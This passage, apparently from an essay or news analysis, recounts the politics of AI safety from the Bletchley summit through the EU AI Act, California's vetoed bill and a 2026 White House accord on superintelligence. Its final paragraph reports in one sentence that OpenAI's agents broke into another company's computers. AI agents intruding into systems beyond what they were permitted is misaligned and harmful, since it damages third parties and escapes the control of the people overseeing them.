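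Governments at the Bletchley Park summit disagreed about how much catastrophic risk from AI mattered. In a speech in London on the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She was making the objection that existential risk distracts from present harms, or something close to it, even as her government signed the summit's declaration.

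The scientists and the celebrity had different roles at Bletchley. Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI safety, modelled loosely on the reports about climate change. He was already advising the British taskforce, whose chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had signed the pause letter. Musk, nine years after his remark about the demon, still drew a bigger audience than the scientists. He attended the summit, and afterwards Sunak interviewed him on a stage in central London for most of an hour.

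### What scientific standing did not win

The preamble of the EU's AI Act, in its final version of 2024, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and human intent, and the act puts extra duties on the makers of the largest models. These duties can't be traced simply to Hinton and Bengio, because EU governments had been discussing rules for general-purpose systems since 2021, and ChatGPT made the gap in the draft obvious.

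In California, Hinton and Bengio both supported a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He objected that it judged models by their size and not by how people used them. Li Fei-Fei, a Stanford professor famous for her work on computer vision, had opposed the bill, as had LeCun and Ng. Newsom then asked Li and other academics to advise him, and in 2025 he signed a milder law that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Politicians can usually find experts to support either side of such a decision, and Newsom could fairly say that he had listened to scientists.

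Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Bengio's panel published its full report that month, in time for the next summit, in Paris. Vice President J. D. Vance did not dispute Bengio's credentials or evidence there, but he told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing".

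Hinton, an insider in the field, briefed members of Congress in September 2026. That month the White House refused binding limits on AI. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" the technology. These arguments are about power and growth, and don't depend on whether Hinton is right about AI. Amodei and Altman, who run AI companies, also called for slower development that month, but they didn't persuade the White House either.

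On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Although OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that July, the accord does not provide for an off switch of the kind Russell described to the Senate in 2023. Ten years before the accord, White House officials had associated superintelligence with science fiction.
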